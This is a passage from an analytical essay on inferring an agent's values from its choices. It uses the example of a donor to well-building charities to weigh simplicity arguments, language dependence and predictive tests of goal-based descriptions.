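We can describe a donor who cares only about histories without listing a million valued histories. We use the same world model and utility as for a donor who cares about wells (1 if the well works, 0 if it doesn't), and add one instruction to value each history at the average of that utility over the worlds in which it could occur. The averaging argument guarantees that both donors make the same choices. The argument from simplicity therefore can't rely on the length of the list to show that a donor probably cares about wells.

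Even the donor who would rather the well had failed can be described briefly, because one rule generates all the strange numbers in her table. An implausible account of her can be almost as short as the intended one, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner.

An analyst might reply that the extra instruction still makes the description longer. If the instruction takes 20 bits to write, and the analyst treats each additional bit as making a description half as probable, then the donor who cares about wells is about a million times as probable as the one who cares about histories. However, this ratio depends on the language in which the analyst writes the descriptions.

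Demski explains why people who measure simplicity by program length don't usually worry about this. Switching to another programming language can lengthen a description by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. As data accumulate, a better theory saves more and more bits, which eventually outweigh the constant. That doesn't happen in the donor's case, because both accounts give each new choice the same probability. A million-to-one preference between them is still a million to one after any number of donations. If translating between two reasonable languages takes 200 bits, a 20-bit difference could easily be reversed by switching languages. For example, in a language designed to describe agents by the observations they seek, the value of a history might be a basic term, and a utility over worlds would need the extra instruction.

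The extra instruction may also add almost no complexity, since the two donors might do the same calculation in their heads, with a different step labelled "utility".

Simplicity supports the claim that she *thinks* in terms of wells much more strongly. If each probability takes ten bits to write down, the model with 21 numbers saves about 10,000 bits over the unrestricted one for ten sensors. For twenty sensors, the saving is over ten million bits. No plausible change of language would reverse that. So if she predicts the readings well, including combinations she has never seen, her model very likely contains something corresponding to the well. The theorems of Richens and colleagues on extracting a world model from a capable agent also support this conclusion.

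Suppose the analyst could measure how much she values several hundred histories, and found that each value matched the chance, given that history, that the well works. An arbitrary list of values would almost never show this pattern, so finding it would support the claim that her values have something to do with wells. She would value either working wells or something calculated from her beliefs about them.

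The best defence of the simplicity argument is that the choice of language isn't arbitrary, because the donor has a particular brain. Perhaps people acquire goals by attaching value to concepts they already use for prediction. If the donor has 1,000 such concepts, picking out any one of them, including "well", takes about ten bits. Valuing histories in proportion to what they indicate about wells might be much harder for a brain to represent, and so much rarer. This seems plausible, and if it is true, the first account is more probable than the second. But it is a claim about how people come to want things, so the evidence for it has to come from psychology or neuroscience, not from counting symbols in a notation the analyst chose.

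### Predicting what she will do next

Whatever she ultimately values, a description in terms of wells should predict her choices in new situations better than a list would. Suppose the charity launches programme D, whose wells work 90% of the time and which sends a satellite image instead of a report. A list of values for A, B and C has no entry for D, but a utility for working wells implies that she will switch from A to D once she believes the 90% figure.

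We make this sort of inference when we explain one another's behaviour by goals and beliefs. It tends to work best when someone faces an unfamiliar choice and has time to think. In routine situations, a simple habit may predict behaviour better. A donor who has given to A every December for ten years will quite possibly do so again, even with D on offer. Some people also follow rules such as "never give to a charity that telephones", which are easier to state as rules about actions than as a utility over worlds.

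The claim that simple goals predict better than simple habits is empirical. It doesn't follow from the axioms of expected utility, which allow an agent's utility to be as complicated as any habit. The analyst can test it by fitting both kinds of description to the agent's choices between A, B and C, then checking which one predicts what she does when D becomes available. The description in terms of wells passes this test if she switches to D and fails if she doesn't.

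The donor who values histories by what they indicate about wells would also switch to D. Her rule covers satellite images as easily as reports because it uses whatever her world model implies about them. An analyst who only wants to forecast donations can describe her either way, and might as well use the shorter description.
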